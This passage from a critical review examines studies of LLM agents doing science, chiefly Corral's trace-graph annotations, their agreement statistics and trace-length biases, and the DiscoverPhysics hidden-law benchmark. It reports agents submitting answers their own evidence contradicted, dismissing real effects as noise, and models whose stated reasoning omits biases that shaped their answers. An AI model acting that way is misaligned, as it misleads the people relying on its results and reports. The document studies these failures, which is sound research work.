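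The example of fixed belief is a silicon simulation run by GPT-4o. The agent needed a force-field file, listed the available files and saw an entry called "SW", named after the Stillinger-Weber force field for silicon. The entry was a directory, but the agent mistook it for a file and put it in the simulation script. Several errors later, the program reported that all eight atoms had been lost from the simulated box. The agent blamed rapid heating or too little equilibration (the time a simulated system gets to settle). The graph contains six hypotheses and no update, and Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that the agent never traced the first error back to its mistaken belief.

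Yet by the time the atoms disappeared, the script pointed to a file inside the directory, "SW/Si.sw". The agent had corrected the path without writing that its earlier belief was wrong. The lost atoms were also a new problem, since the program must read the force field before it can move any atoms. GPT-4o may well have handled that problem badly. But a missing "updates to" link in the graph could mean either that the agent never changed its belief or that it changed the belief without saying so, as it did here.

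The contradiction without repair is the most convincing of the four. Claude proposed an isopropyl ester and simulated its spectrum. The simulation predicted a signal from six hydrogens at 1.46 parts per million (the unit for a signal's position), but the measured spectrum had a signal from only three hydrogens, at 1.43. Claude noticed the difference and concluded, "So this isn't isopropyl ester." It still submitted the isopropyl ester as its final answer, reasoning that simulations are approximate.

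That excuse doesn't work because, although a simulation can easily misplace a signal, the number of hydrogens follows directly from the structure, and an isopropyl group always has six in its two methyl groups. The agent also cited a four-peaked signal at 5.05 as key support for its answer. By the standard rule, a hydrogen with n equivalent neighbours gives n + 1 peaks. The lone hydrogen in an isopropyl group has six neighbours, so it should give seven peaks. Four peaks imply three neighbours, so this signal also contradicted the agent's answer, which the agent missed.

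### What the agreement figures measure

Three experts reviewed the annotations for a sample of 25 traces. They agreed with one another on 92.6% of the labels and with the annotating model on 95.7%. Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that the model performs within the range of human experts.

The figures don't support this, because the experts checked the model's existing labels instead of labelling the traces from scratch and comparing the results. Ríos-García and colleagues describe the experts' responses as heavily skewed towards "correct". "Agreement with the model" is the share of its labels that an expert approved, so a reviewer who approved every label without reading it would have 100% agreement.

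Cohen's kappa is a standard correction for agreement that could arise by chance. If p_o is the observed agreement and p_c the agreement expected by chance, then

κ = (p_o − p_c) / (1 − p_c)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce. The experts' average kappa was 0.067. Ríos-García and colleagues also report a prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK) of 0.853, where

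PABAK = 2p_o − 1

This is what kappa would be if chance agreement were always 50%, as it is for two people tossing fair coins.

A veterinary example shows how the two can differ. Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, describe two examiners who checked the left eyes of 60 dogs and judged whether each dog should breed. The examiners agreed on 53 dogs, or 88%, but 52 of these were "yes" and only one was "no". Two people who nearly always say "yes" will often agree by chance, so kappa was just 0.18. When Kowalska and colleagues rebalanced the 53 agreements to 27 "yes" and 26 "no", kappa rose to 0.77. PABAK is 0.77 in both cases because it depends only on the total number of agreements.

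Ríos-García and colleagues attribute their low kappa to the same imbalance. That explanation is correct but incomplete, because at least one pair of experts also failed to agree on which steps to reject. Counts reconstructed from the published percentages show that, of 542 labelled steps, the first expert in that pair rejected about 39 and the second about 4, and they disagreed on about 43. Since 39 and 4 add up to 43, they can't have rejected any of the same steps. Their observed agreement was 92.1% and their chance agreement 92.2%, which gives the reported kappa of −0.014. PABAK for the same pair is 0.841.

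The same reconstruction for links gives 56 rejections by the first expert and one by the second, again with no overlap. The first and third experts did reject some of the same labels, and their kappas are about 0.2. The overall figure of 0.067 is the average of six such kappas, four of which are slightly below zero.

The experts therefore agreed that most of the labels were acceptable, but mostly disagreed about which ones were wrong. PABAK can't show this disagreement. Kowalska and colleagues recommend using it to help interpret kappa, not to replace it, and *Virtual audits of the urban streetscape*, which used both to compare ratings of streets, warns against treating them as measures of the same kind of agreement. For Corral, the 95.7% is reasonable evidence that the model's labels and links are usually defensible, but much weaker evidence that an expert starting from an unlabelled trace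 would produce the same graph.

Lee and colleagues provide a rare comparison between labelling links independently and editing a model's labels. Two people independently labelled each of 31 traces and could answer "no link" for any pair of steps. Their agreement was high, at 0.92 after correcting for chance, over 122,630 pairs. The researchers then had language models draw the links and scored them with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both wrong and missed links. The best model scored 0.646 against the independent human labels. When the researchers edited the model's output and used the result as the reference, the score was 0.869. Lee and colleagues used 14 types of link and a different kind of trace, so the drop for Corral could be smaller or larger. But the comparison suggests that people who start from a model's labels leave many of them unchanged, and that the resulting agreement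 overstates the model's accuracy.

Human labels can be wrong too. In *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026), one annotator said an agent had wasted resources by repeating a search, but the trace shows that it had sensibly broadened a query that was too specific. Ríos-García and colleagues also had experts mark 773 traces by hand for behaviours such as planning, attempts at validation and hallucination. After joint calibration, only one expert marked each trace, so a similar mistake could easily go uncorrected. The marks also apply to separate steps, so they can't replace the links in showing whether an agent used a result.

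### Why missed links matter most

A reviewer who only approves or rejects existing links may not notice one that the annotator missed. This is the most serious gap in the validation, because all five breakdowns in the table require something to be absent. If an agent tests a hypothesis and the annotator misses the link, the graph wrongly shows an untested claim. A missed link can also hide a productive pattern, because the program detects one only when every link is present.

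The annotator could miss links for several reasons. One is that it was told to omit any link it was uncertain about. This is sensible for avoiding false links, but it leads to more recorded breakdowns where the agent's reasoning is merely hard to follow.

The annotator also read each trace in windows of 20 messages, with each new window starting 15 messages after the last. The first window covers messages 1 to 20 and the second covers 16 to 35, so messages 15 and 21 never appear together, although they are only about three agent steps apart. At best, the annotator working on message 21 would have had a short label for message 15 without its text. The windows therefore make it hard to see the link when an agent returns late in a run to an early spectrum, as a good chemist does.

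The scheme has no direct link from evidence to a test, so an agent that sees a white solid and immediately heats it is counted as using the evidence only if it also writes an interpretation. Evidence also cannot link to a final answer unless the annotator labels that answer a commitment as well, a label the instructions reserve for answers without full support. Every tool result counts as evidence, even a message confirming that a file has been copied. A sensible agent would not reason further about such a message, but the published definition treats it as unused evidence. The program also deleted 2,822 links that did not fit the permitted combinations, and some of these may have been the only link from a result to anything that followed.

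Because one instance marks the whole trace, small error rates matter. Suppose an agent uses all ten of its results, but the annotator has a 5% chance of missing each use. The chance that the graph shows at least one unused result is then 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The true error rate is unknown, and the calculation assumes that the misses are independent. Still, an annotator that is right about almost every individual result could mark a large share of traces by mistake.

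Missed links can make a breakdown look more or less common than it is. The upward bias is clearest for untested claims and evidence non-uptake, because their templates require only one step and the absence of a link. The reported rates for these two are more likely to be too high than too low, while those for productive patterns are more likely to be too low. A contradiction without repair needs a "contradicts" link, so if the annotator misses that link, the breakdown disappears from the graph. Independent labelling of even 25 traces, with "no link" as a possible answer, would show how large these errors are.

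### The annotator and the agent's own account

Claude Sonnet 4.5 annotated traces from three models, including its own. Ríos-García and colleagues chose it because it gave the best balance of quality and cost in a pilot, and two experts then refined its instructions on 50 traces. But a model may follow its own style of reasoning more easily, and so draw more links in its own traces. It might also overlook the same problems as the agent and accept an interpretation that another reader would question. The size and direction of any such effect are unknown, but it is more likely to distort comparisons between Claude and the other two models than comparisons between tasks for a single model. Lee and colleagues avoided the problem by using Google's Gemini models to annotate traces from five models made by other developers.

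Even a perfect annotator would have only the agent's written account of its reasoning. *Research with AI Agents* (2026) cites experiments in which social biases influenced a model's answers but did not appear in its stated reasoning, and notes that later work found the same in current reasoning models. Computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati, in Science News, compares a reasoning model to someone who, on the phone with a fitness trainer, makes the noises of doing ten crunches without doing any. The comparison doesn't apply to tool calls and their results, which record what happened and would show if an agent never heated the solid. The record of an agent's hypotheses, judgements and commitments depends much more on what it chose to write.

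The "informs" link is the easiest to misread, because it looks like a claim about cause. Lee and colleagues measured which steps in a trace causally influenced later ones, and these influences did not match the links in the text. An agent could cite a spectrum that had no effect on its answer, or rely on one that it never mentioned. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for tracing evidence in agents, distinguishes whether a result supports a claim from whether a step depended on that result. A reader can judge support by comparing the result with the claim, but testing dependence requires an intervention, such as removing the result and running the agent again. If Claude had behaved the same way without the list of 20 structures, that would be much better evidence that it had ignored the list than a missing link in a graph.

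## Productive and faulty reasoning patterns compared across task types

Ríos-García and colleagues turned agents' traces into graphs and found that in 68% of them the agent left at least one piece of evidence unused. In 53% it left a claim untested, and in 71% it never revised a hypothesis. The graphs also show sound reasoning. In 65% of traces the agent gathered evidence first and formed a hypothesis from it. In 26% it replaced a hypothesis because of evidence, and in 7% it put one hypothesis to several independent tests. Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that agents can execute scientific workflows but don't reason scientifically, and that they reason the same way whatever the task demands.

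### What the headline rates count

The agents seldom revised their hypotheses, but when they did, evidence nearly always prompted it. In 71% of traces the agent never revised a hypothesis, and in another 26% evidence prompted a revision. Together these cover 97% of traces, so agents revised only for some other reason in at most 3%.

It is harder to tell whether the agents should have changed their minds more often, because a fixed belief counts as a breakdown even if the first hypothesis was right. Suppose an agent proposes silver, sees that the white solid does not dissolve in hot water but does dissolve in ammonia, and answers "silver". It has done everything well, but its graph still shows a fixed belief. If first hypotheses are right half the time, an agent that reasons flawlessly will show this breakdown in half of its traces.

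Science News reports that agents used contradictory evidence to change their output "only 26 percent of the time", but that is a percentage of all traces, including those in which nothing contradicted the hypothesis. A more useful figure would be the share of contradicted hypotheses that the agent went on to revise, which the published rates allow us to estimate only roughly. Claude revised a hypothesis after a refutation in 41% of its traces and left a contradiction unresolved in 23%, compared with 21% and 24% for GPT-4o. One trace can contain both, so these numbers don't give exact shares. Still, they suggest that N. M. Anoop Krishnan, one of the study's authors, overstated the problem, at least for Claude, in telling Science News that an AI with clear evidence against its line of investigation "refuses to change the hypothesis or the plan".

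The low rate of convergent evidence may partly reflect the order in which agents work. The template requires several tests of one hypothesis. A chemist who collects three spectra and then proposes a structure that fits all of them has convergent evidence in the ordinary sense. But the annotator would probably not count the spectra as tests of that hypothesis, because they were collected before it was proposed. Since 65% of traces contain a hypothesis formed from earlier evidence, this could affect many of them.

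### Differences between the three models

The table gives the share of each model's traces that contain each pattern at least once, averaged over the environments. The first five rows are breakdowns and the last four are productive patterns.

| Pattern | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence non-uptake | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| Fixed belief | 57% | 78% | 82% |
| Untested claim | 48% | 44% | 72% |
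| Contradiction without repair | 23% | 24% | 8% |
| Premature commitment | 5% | 10% | 11% |
| Hypothesis formed from evidence | 63% | 78% | 51% |
| Evidence-guided test redesign | 47% | 62% | 16% |
| Refutation-driven revision | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| Convergent evidence from several tests | 13% | 2% | 6% |

Ríos-García and colleagues say that breakdowns are more prevalent than productive patterns in every model. Their numbers support this only in total, and breakdowns have more chances to occur because the paper defines 11 of them and only 7 productive patterns. The average productive pattern occurs in 36% of Claude's traces and the average breakdown in 30%. For GPT-4o, the averages are 36% and 29%. Only gpt-oss has a higher average for breakdowns, at 24% compared with 16% for productive patterns. Neither the totals nor the averages deserve much weight, because adding a rare pattern of either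 kind could shift the balance.

The paper's appendix is also inconsistent. Its text cites the full version of this table but gives different figures. It reports non-uptake in 88% of traces for both Claude and GPT-4o, refutation-driven revision in 4% and 1%, and evidence-guided test redesign in at most 1%. The table puts test redesign at 47% and 62%. The text mentions two annotated models rather than three, so it may describe an earlier round of annotation, before the experts refined the instructions. If so, the new instructions raised the measured rate of test redesign from at most 1% of traces to about half. The absolute rates would then depend heavily on the wording of the instructions, and only comparisons within one round of annotation would mean much.

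### Longer traces have more chances to show a fault

In the first row of the table, Claude, the strongest of the three models, ignored evidence in 81% of its traces, while gpt-oss, the weakest as a ReAct agent, did so in only 35%. Yet Claude also revised its hypotheses after a refutation in about three times as many traces as gpt-oss. These results are hard to reconcile if both measure how well a model uses evidence.

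The likely explanation is that one instance marks the whole trace. If an agent ignores each piece of evidence with probability q, independently of the others, the chance that a trace with n pieces shows the fault is

1 − (1 − q)^n

With q at 5%, a trace with 20 pieces of evidence has a 64% chance of showing the fault, compared with 23% for a trace with 5 pieces, even though the agent is equally careful in both. An annotator who misses links also raises the measured fault rate more in long traces, which adds to this effect.

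If the two models had the same q, Claude's graphs would need to hold about 3.9 times as many pieces of evidence as gpt-oss's to explain Claude's 81% and gpt-oss's 35%, since ln(0.19)/ln(0.65) ≈ 3.9. The same calculation for refutation-driven revision, with 41% and 13%, gives 3.8. If Claude's traces offered nearly four times as many opportunities of both kinds, that would therefore account for both differences.

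Ríos-García and colleagues don't publish the number of pieces of evidence per graph, but there are signs that it differs widely between models. They report that Claude tends to make more tool calls than the other two models. Of the 20,749 quotations that failed the check against the original messages, 13,400 came from Claude's traces and 1,355 from gpt-oss's, although the researchers balanced the sample across models. Bigger graphs would produce more such failures. Formatting errors affected 41% of gpt-oss's runs and may also have cut some of its investigations short.

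Trace length can't explain every difference in the table. Although gpt-oss had fewer opportunities to leave claims untested, it did so in 72% of its traces, against 48% for Claude, so it probably does test its claims less. Claude and GPT-4o have nearly the same rate of non-uptake, which suggests that their traces contain similar amounts of evidence or that differences in length and care cancel out. But Claude revised after a refutation in twice as many traces as GPT-4o, and that difference looks more likely to be real.

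The obvious remedy is to divide each count by the number of opportunities, such as ignored results by all results, untested hypotheses by all hypotheses, and revisions by contradictions. In *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025) labelled 28 elements of reasoning, such as verification and backtracking, in 192,000 model traces. Longer traces contained more of these elements, so they divided each trace's contribution by the logarithm of its length. This correction is rough, but it makes it easier to compare models whose traces differ in length.

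### Whether agents adapt their reasoning to the task

Ríos-García and colleagues report evidence non-uptake in 82% of traces from workflow domains, 66% from retrosynthesis and 60% from hypothesis-driven domains.

These numbers fit poorly with the claim that agents don't adapt. Agents left evidence unused less often in hypothesis-driven tasks, which depend on evidence more than workflows do. A scientist who adapted sensibly would shift in the same direction, though ideally to a figure well below 60%. The paper also notes that graphs from hypothesis-driven domains are the densest, and relates this to the greater need in those domains to revise beliefs, which is a kind of adaptation.

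Trace length doesn't explain the gap between task types, though it might explain the gap between models. Among the hypothesis-driven domains, runs average 15 agent messages in circuit inference and spectroscopy and 39 in ion identification. Averages in the four workflow domains range from 17 to 30. With each domain weighted equally, both groups average about 23. If each message has one result and the lapse rate is 5%, the formula above predicts non-uptake in 68% of workflow traces and 65% of hypothesis-driven ones, a difference of 3 points compared with the observed 22.

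A better explanation is that workflows produce more results that need no further thought, such as routine file confirmations, which the graphs still count as evidence. The annotator labeled routine file operations separately, so one could recalculate the 82% from the annotations without those results. Until someone does, it is unclear how careless workflow agents are with evidence.

However, some unused evidence in workflows does matter. *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (2026) examined agents on tasks including body tracking and keypoint tracking. The agents could plot and view their intermediate results. Some looked at the wrong thing, some looked at the right image but missed the problem, and some saw the problem but dismissed it. In every task where agents viewed images, these failures outnumbered the improvements, and the underlying errors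 persisted across iterations. Corral's template would mark ignoring such a plot the same way as ignoring a file confirmation.

Ríos-García and colleagues also make an argument about scope. They plot the average rates of productive patterns and breakdowns against the four scopes, see no systematic shift, and infer that agents apply a fixed repertoire however complex the task becomes. But the averages don't cover the same domains at every scope. Five domains have a first and second scope, three have a third, and only force microscopy, with a single task, has a fourth. The averages also combine whole families of patterns, so a rise in one breakdown can hide a fall in another. An agent might test its hypotheses more carefully in the fifteen-ion task than in the five-ion task without changing the average much.

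The evidence better supports a weaker version of the claim. Breakdowns occur in every domain and at every scope, and nothing in the study shows agents reasoning in a markedly more disciplined way when the task calls for it. Supporting the stronger version would require the rates of testing and revision per opportunity in each domain, and a standard for good adaptation. Human scientists doing the same tasks could provide that standard, but the study did not include any.

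Li and colleagues find that models change their reasoning with the type of problem, but in an unhelpful way. They gave 15 models the same 30 problems, which ranged from well-structured story problems to open-ended case analyses and needed no expert knowledge. They scored each element of reasoning from 0 (absent) to 2 (clearly present), corrected for length. From the well-structured to the open-ended problems, the average score fell by 0.39 for managing goals and by 0.16 for awareness of one's own limits. The models also checked their steps and overall progress much less. Li and colleagues suggest that models learn to check their work by training on problems with verifiable answers, and so check less when nobody can recompute the answer. The models used no tools, and another language model did the labelling, so the result doesn't transfer directly to laboratory agents. If laboratory agents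 do behave this way, it would be a worse failure than reasoning the same way on every task, because an open-ended problem gives a model fewer other ways to discover a mistake.

Newer models may be better at revising beliefs than those in Corral. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) tested models against Bayes' rule, which gives the probability a hypothesis should have after a new result. Models that answered without reasoning first broke the rule, while modern reasoning models computed the correct probabilities exactly and stayed consistent over more than ten data points. These models can evidently update when asked to, but this does not show that they do so unprompted in the middle of an investigation. In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026), an agent that planned its own work went from hypotheses to tests to evidence, and then to further hypotheses or tests, but never wrote down a belief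 and revised it in light of the evidence.

### What experts marked by hand

The graphs depend on a language model's reading of each trace, but experts marked 773 traces by hand. These cover both scaffolds but only two models, Claude and GPT-4o. The table gives the number of times each behaviour occurred.

| Marker | Claude, ReAct | Claude, tool calling | GPT-4o, ReAct | GPT-4o, tool calling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
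| Validation attempt | 413 | 378 | 243 | 399 |
| Missing validation | 61 | 74 | 60 | 81 |
| Backtracking from a dead end | 77 | 44 | 27 | 28 |
| Reasoning from evidence | 392 | 290 | 69 | 49 |
| Wrong reasoning | 319 | 332 | 184 | 138 |
| Loop | 255 | 401 | 390 | 419 |
| Early final answer | 19 | 26 | 57 | 76 |

The experts marked a loop when the agent repeated tool calls without taking in new information, so loops are the closest match here to evidence non-uptake. They found 1,465 loops, almost two per trace. Backtracking, where the agent recognises a dead end and tries something else, occurred 176 times, or about once in every four or five traces. Like the graphs, these counts show that the agents often carried on regardless of the evidence and seldom changed their approach.

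The experts' counts are more favorable on checking. They found 1,433 attempts to validate a result and only 276 places where the agent should have checked and didn't, though some of the attempts may have been poor. Early answers were also fairly rare, at 178, and three quarters of them came from GPT-4o.

The raw counts have the same weakness as the graph rates. Claude has twice as many instances of wrong reasoning as GPT-4o (651 against 322), but it also wrote down far more reasoning, so the counts alone don't show that the stronger model reasons worse. The experts credited Claude with 682 statements that connected a hypothesis to evidence, and GPT-4o with 118. Claude has about one instance of wrong reasoning for each of these statements, and GPT-4o has nearly three.

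Ríos-García and colleagues break the counts down by model and scaffold but not by type of task, so the markers can't show whether agents adapt to the type of task. The markers would be well suited to that comparison, because the traces come from all eight domains and a human reader is less likely than a template to count a file confirmation as ignored evidence.

### Whether the faults go with wrong answers

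No published analysis of the Corral traces appears to have checked whether agents that ignore evidence get more answers wrong. Ríos-García and colleagues describe how agents reach their answers, whether or not those answers are correct, and don't compare how often any pattern occurs in successful and failed runs.

Non-uptake, or ignoring evidence, is most common in workflow domains, where scores tend to be higher, and in Claude, which solved the most tasks. These crude comparisons do not show that ignoring evidence helps, because they do not separate its effect from those of trace length, task type and model ability.

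Such mixing can just as easily create a link in the expected direction, even if the fault does no harm. Suppose that in easy tasks, traces are short, 40% of them show the fault, and agents succeed 80% of the time. In hard tasks, traces are long, 80% show the fault, and agents succeed 20% of the time. With equal numbers of each, agents succeed in 40% of the traces with the fault and 65% of those without it. Pooling the tasks would therefore produce a gap of 25 percentage points, all of it due to difficulty.

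The same doubt applies to findings from other settings. *TRACES* (2026), which labelled the steps in models' answers to mathematics problems, found more loops in incorrect answers than in correct ones. Li and colleagues found that verification took up a 71% smaller share of the reasoning in models' incorrect traces than in correct ones. Harder problems may have caused the looping and the reduced verification as well as the wrong answers.

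Labels that cover only failures are even weaker. *Proof of Time* (2026), a benchmark in which agents judge scientific ideas, used a language model to sort 615 failed runs by their main cause. The model attributed 38% to faulty reasoning, 36% to retrieval or tool problems, 9% to stopping too early and 5% to misreading evidence. Without the same count for successful runs, these percentages can't show which faults make failure more likely. The model judged that agents in successful runs typically found and verified the relevant evidence before committing to an answer, but it also identified redundant steps and lucky guesses among those runs.

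Many errors in a trace are harmless. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 237 traces and found 24 with a correct answer and a reasoning error. In 22 of these, the argument for the answer still held, in some cases because the model had repaired the error. In the other two, the model reached the correct answer by luck. Anyone analyzing Corral would also have to check whether the final answer depended on the faulty step.

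*From Evidence to Action* (2026) comes closer to what is needed, because it reports how often agents succeeded once their investigation was complete. The agents had to investigate with tools and then act. Depending on the configuration, the investigation was incomplete in 37% to 67% of the episodes with an attempted action. When agents acted on complete evidence, nine of the ten configurations succeeded at least 93% of the time, and the tenth 83%. Some cases may be easier both to investigate and to act on, but success rates this high suggest little separate weakness in the action itself.

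The best way to remove the effect of difficulty is to compare successful and failed runs at the same task by the same model. *ScienceIDE* (2026) includes such comparisons for scientific programming, drawn from 358 attempts at 85 tasks by two much newer models, Fable 5.1 and Astra. In three tasks involving an astrophysics code, nine failed attempts made the same change to a logarithm in a routine that wasn't at fault. In a successful attempt at one of those tasks, Astra corrected the faulty constant in another module. Both the failed and the successful repairs passed the agents' own tests, which only compared repeated runs of the new code with each other. A template that looks for a link between a claim and a test would match both, because it doesn't check whether the test could have exposed the mistake. These comparisons don't prove cause, since a language model that knew the outcomes helped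 with the review, and 17 of the 125 failures remained unexplained.

There are too few annotated Corral traces for the same approach. The 626 traces cover 115 tasks and three models, an average of fewer than two per pairing of task and model. But the full set of runs has five attempts at each task, and another experiment has fifteen. One could pick tasks that a model solves on only some attempts, annotate all the attempts with the final answers hidden, and measure how often each fault occurs relative to the opportunities for it. The experts' marker for wrong reasoning would not be suitable, because its definition requires an incorrect conclusion.

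Even a clean association would not explain why the agent ignored the evidence, which requires an intervention to establish. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* reversed the evidence in biological data and found that agents responded to the reversal more often when the gene names were hidden. The agents could analyse the data, but what they already knew about the genes seems to have overridden it. A similar test in Corral could swap in the spectrum of a less familiar molecule to see whether the agent's proposed structure changes.

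## Experiments in simulated worlds with hidden laws

Hiding gene names is one way to stop an agent from answering from memory. Another is to test it in a simulated world with invented laws. If an agent in an ordinary physics simulation reports that gravity weakens with the square of the distance, it may have worked this out from its measurements or remembered it from a textbook. If the simulated gravity weakens with the cube of the distance instead, the textbook answer is wrong and the agent has to rely on its measurements.

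An agent can't recall an invented law, but it can still use its other knowledge. For example, it can check which of the force laws it knows fits, as a physicist might. *PhysGym* (Chen, Piękos and colleagues, 2025) controls how much background knowledge the agent receives, which helps to separate what the agent already knew from what it learns by experiment.

### How DiscoverPhysics works

In *DiscoverPhysics*, Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran 11 language models as agents in 22 simulated worlds, each with its own law of motion. In one world the force fades exponentially with distance, in another it alternates between attraction and repulsion, and in a third some of the particles exerting it are invisible. They released 11 of the worlds and kept the rest private to protect the test.

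In each round, the agent chooses the particles' starting positions and velocities and the times at which to measure them. In some worlds, it also chooses their charges or masses. The simulator moves the particles under the hidden law and returns their tracks with 5% noise. The agent can also write a candidate law and have a program fit its constants to the data so far. After at most 16 rounds, it submits an explanation in words and a Python function that predicts motion. The opening prompt warns that the laws may differ from those of our universe.

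A run passes only if it meets two conditions. First, the submitted law has to predict the motion of particles the agent never saw, with

mean squared position error / variance of the true positions < 0.1

Wiemann and colleagues call this 10% error, but the quantities are squared, so the typical error can be as large as √0.1, or about 32%, of the spread of the positions. Second, the explanation must score at least 9 out of 10 with a judge model, Claude Opus 4.6, which grades it against a rubric that experts wrote for that world.

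The published rubric is for a world with a Yukawa force, an attraction that fades exponentially beyond a certain distance (the screening length, here 2 units). For full marks, the agent must identify the exponential fading, estimate a screening length between roughly 1 and 4 units, and work out that one adjustable property sets the source's strength and the other sets the probe's inertia.

DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model, proposed that the force in this world falls as distance to the power 1.5. This mistake is easy to make with data from close to the source. Between distances of 1 and 4, the standard two-dimensional Yukawa force falls by a factor of about 12, compared with 8 under the agent's law. Between 4 and 8, the true force falls by another factor of 11, compared with less than 3 under the agent's law. A few probes far from the source would have exposed the difference. The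 judge gave the explanation 3 out of 10, although the rubric allots 4 to 6 points to a generic power law. The run would have failed with either score, but the judge evidently does not always follow the rubric.

### Two runs in the same world

Wiemann and colleagues also describe two runs by Claude Opus 4.7 in a world where the force oscillates as cos(πt/2). The force is attractive at t = 0, zero at t = 1, equally strong but repulsive at t = 2, and fully attractive again at t = 4.

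In the successful run, the agent began by testing a wide range of positions and times and noticed that its probes' velocities were oscillating. It then measured over much longer periods, concluded that the force must depend on time, checked this with the fitting program and submitted the correct law in the fourth round.

The failed run differed only in the random seed. It also began with a broad sweep, but the agent looked at the early motion and guessed an attraction that is constant in time and falls with distance as 1/r. It then measured at very short times. At t = 0.2 the oscillating force has lost only about 5% of its strength, so a constant force and an oscillating one predict nearly the same motion. In the third round the agent asked for a fit, which failed with an error. The agent then measured at even shorter times and submitted the constant law in the fifth round, with eleven rounds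 unused.

The successful run stopped even earlier, so stopping early was not in itself the mistake. That run differed in that its second experiment could have proved the agent wrong.

### Results, and how prediction and explanation come apart

The table gives the results for seven of the eleven models. Each model had five attempts at every world.

| Model | Mean explanation score (0 to 1) | Normalised prediction error | Worlds passed in one attempt | Worlds passed in five attempts |
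|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.61 | 0.01 | 26.4% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.59 | 0.002 | 21.7% | 36.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.33 | 0.1 | 4.5% | 9.1% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.29 | 0.8 | 2.6% | 9.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.28 | 2.8 | 1.8% | 9.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.29 | 6.7 | 0.9% | 4.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.22 | 1.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Opus solved 11 of the 22 worlds at least once, and GPT-5.5 solved 8. Of its 110 runs, Opus passed about 29, and GPT-5.5 passed about 24 of the same number. On the worlds it solved at least once, Opus averaged about 2.6 passes in five runs, and GPT-5.5 averaged about 3. Opus leads because it solved more worlds, though it was no more reliable on the ones it solved. The jump from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 shows how quickly such results go out of date. The only model here that also took part in Corral, gpt-oss-120b, passed no runs.

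GPT-5.5 predicted trajectories best, with a fifth of Opus's error, but did not explain the worlds better. Opus's explanation score was 0.02 higher, which is within the standard error of 0.03 and so doesn't show that Opus understood more. The failure analysis in the appendix gives stronger evidence that GPT-5.5 could predict well without explaining the world. GPT-5.5 met the prediction threshold in 35 of its 55 runs on the public worlds but passed only about 24 runs across all 22 worlds, so at least 11 of those 35 must have failed on the explanation.

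This can happen because a formula with several adjustable constants can match the tracks closely without containing the mechanism that produced them. Conversely, in a world with an ordinary inverse-square attraction, four of GPT-5.5's five runs found the correct force but failed on a test particle heading straight for the source. The force becomes very large near the source, and one submitted program sent the particle far out of the scene.

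The scoring may explain some of the gap. In a world with a fractional field equation, a variant of the usual equation for gravity, Qwen3.5 proposed an inverse-square force with a constant of about 0.16. The raw prediction error was 0.0005, but the judge gave the proposal 5 out of 10 for assuming what the judge called a standard two-dimensional law. The standard force in two dimensions actually falls as 1/r, as in the benchmark's own gravity world. A fractional equation of order one half gives exactly an inverse-square force with a constant of 1/(2π), or 0.159, and the failure analysis lists the same constant as that world's analytic value. The agent therefore probably had the force right and lost marks for not naming the equation that produces it.

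### What agents gain from choosing their own experiments

Wiemann and colleagues varied the number of rounds. Opus passed more worlds, explained them better and predicted more accurately with each increase. GPT-5.5 started well ahead and gave better explanations than Opus at 2, 4 and 8 rounds. Its explanations and pass rate did not improve significantly beyond four rounds, but its prediction error kept falling.

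They interpret the plateau as a sign that GPT-5.5 settles on a law early and then refines the constants, so more data would improve the fit without changing the idea. This is plausible, but the same plateau would appear if GPT-5.5 quickly explained every world whose law it could think of, and further measurements didn't help it think of the remaining laws. The traces could distinguish these explanations by showing whether the agent tries new kinds of law in later rounds.

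In a second comparison, the simulator chose the starting conditions at random and the agent only analysed the results. Opus and GPT-5.5 both did better with experiments they chose themselves, Opus by more, so their choices carried useful information. Random starting conditions are a weak baseline, though, and a fixed plan that covers short and long distances and times would be a stronger one. The open-weight models did about equally well either way. Wiemann and colleagues infer that these models do not exploit their experiments, but the models pass so little that a difference would be hard to detect.

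### Why the failed runs failed

For the 11 public worlds, Wiemann and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 summarise each run that missed the prediction threshold and assign the failure one main cause.

| Main cause of failure | Opus 4.7 (30 runs) | GPT-5.5 (20 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Never considered the right kind of law | 6 | 9 |
| Experiments did not discriminate between hypotheses | 8 | 1 |
| Program failed when particles came very close | 2 | 8 |
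| Code did not match the stated idea | 5 | 0 |
| Dismissed a real effect as noise | 4 | 0 |
| Ignored warnings from the fitting program | 2 | 2 |
| Stopped experimenting too soon | 3 | 0 |

In 15 of the 50 runs, the agent never considered the right kind of law. Uninformative experiments and early stopping together account for 12 runs, so the counts don't support the claim in the paper's main text that insufficient experimentation causes most failures.

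Hidden structure was the hardest for agents to find. One world contains 30 fixed particles of three hidden species, one of which repels. In all ten runs there, the agent submitted a law in which every particle pulls equally. In two of those runs, Opus worked out from the data that the particles differed, then dismissed the finding as overfitting. In another run, in the world with invisible particles, Opus measured an acceleration 6.7 times what the visible particles could produce and attributed it to noise and chaotic motion. No agent in that world proposed that anything was hidden. Because the true law is known in these worlds, the contradictory evidence that Opus dismissed in these three runs was certainly important.

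The mismatches between code and idea are more ordinary. In one Opus run in the Yukawa world, the agent had the correct form of the law but fixed its overall strength at the wrong value. The fitting program could adjust only the screening constant, so it changed that from 0.5 to 0.275, which compensated for the error. The agent submitted the law without inspecting the new fit.

The breakdown of failures is approximate, because Opus classified its own failures as well as GPT-5.5's and many runs failed in more than one way. It also leaves out every run with good predictions but a poor explanation, and those runs would show most clearly when a model had fitted the data without understanding it.

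### Altered textbook laws

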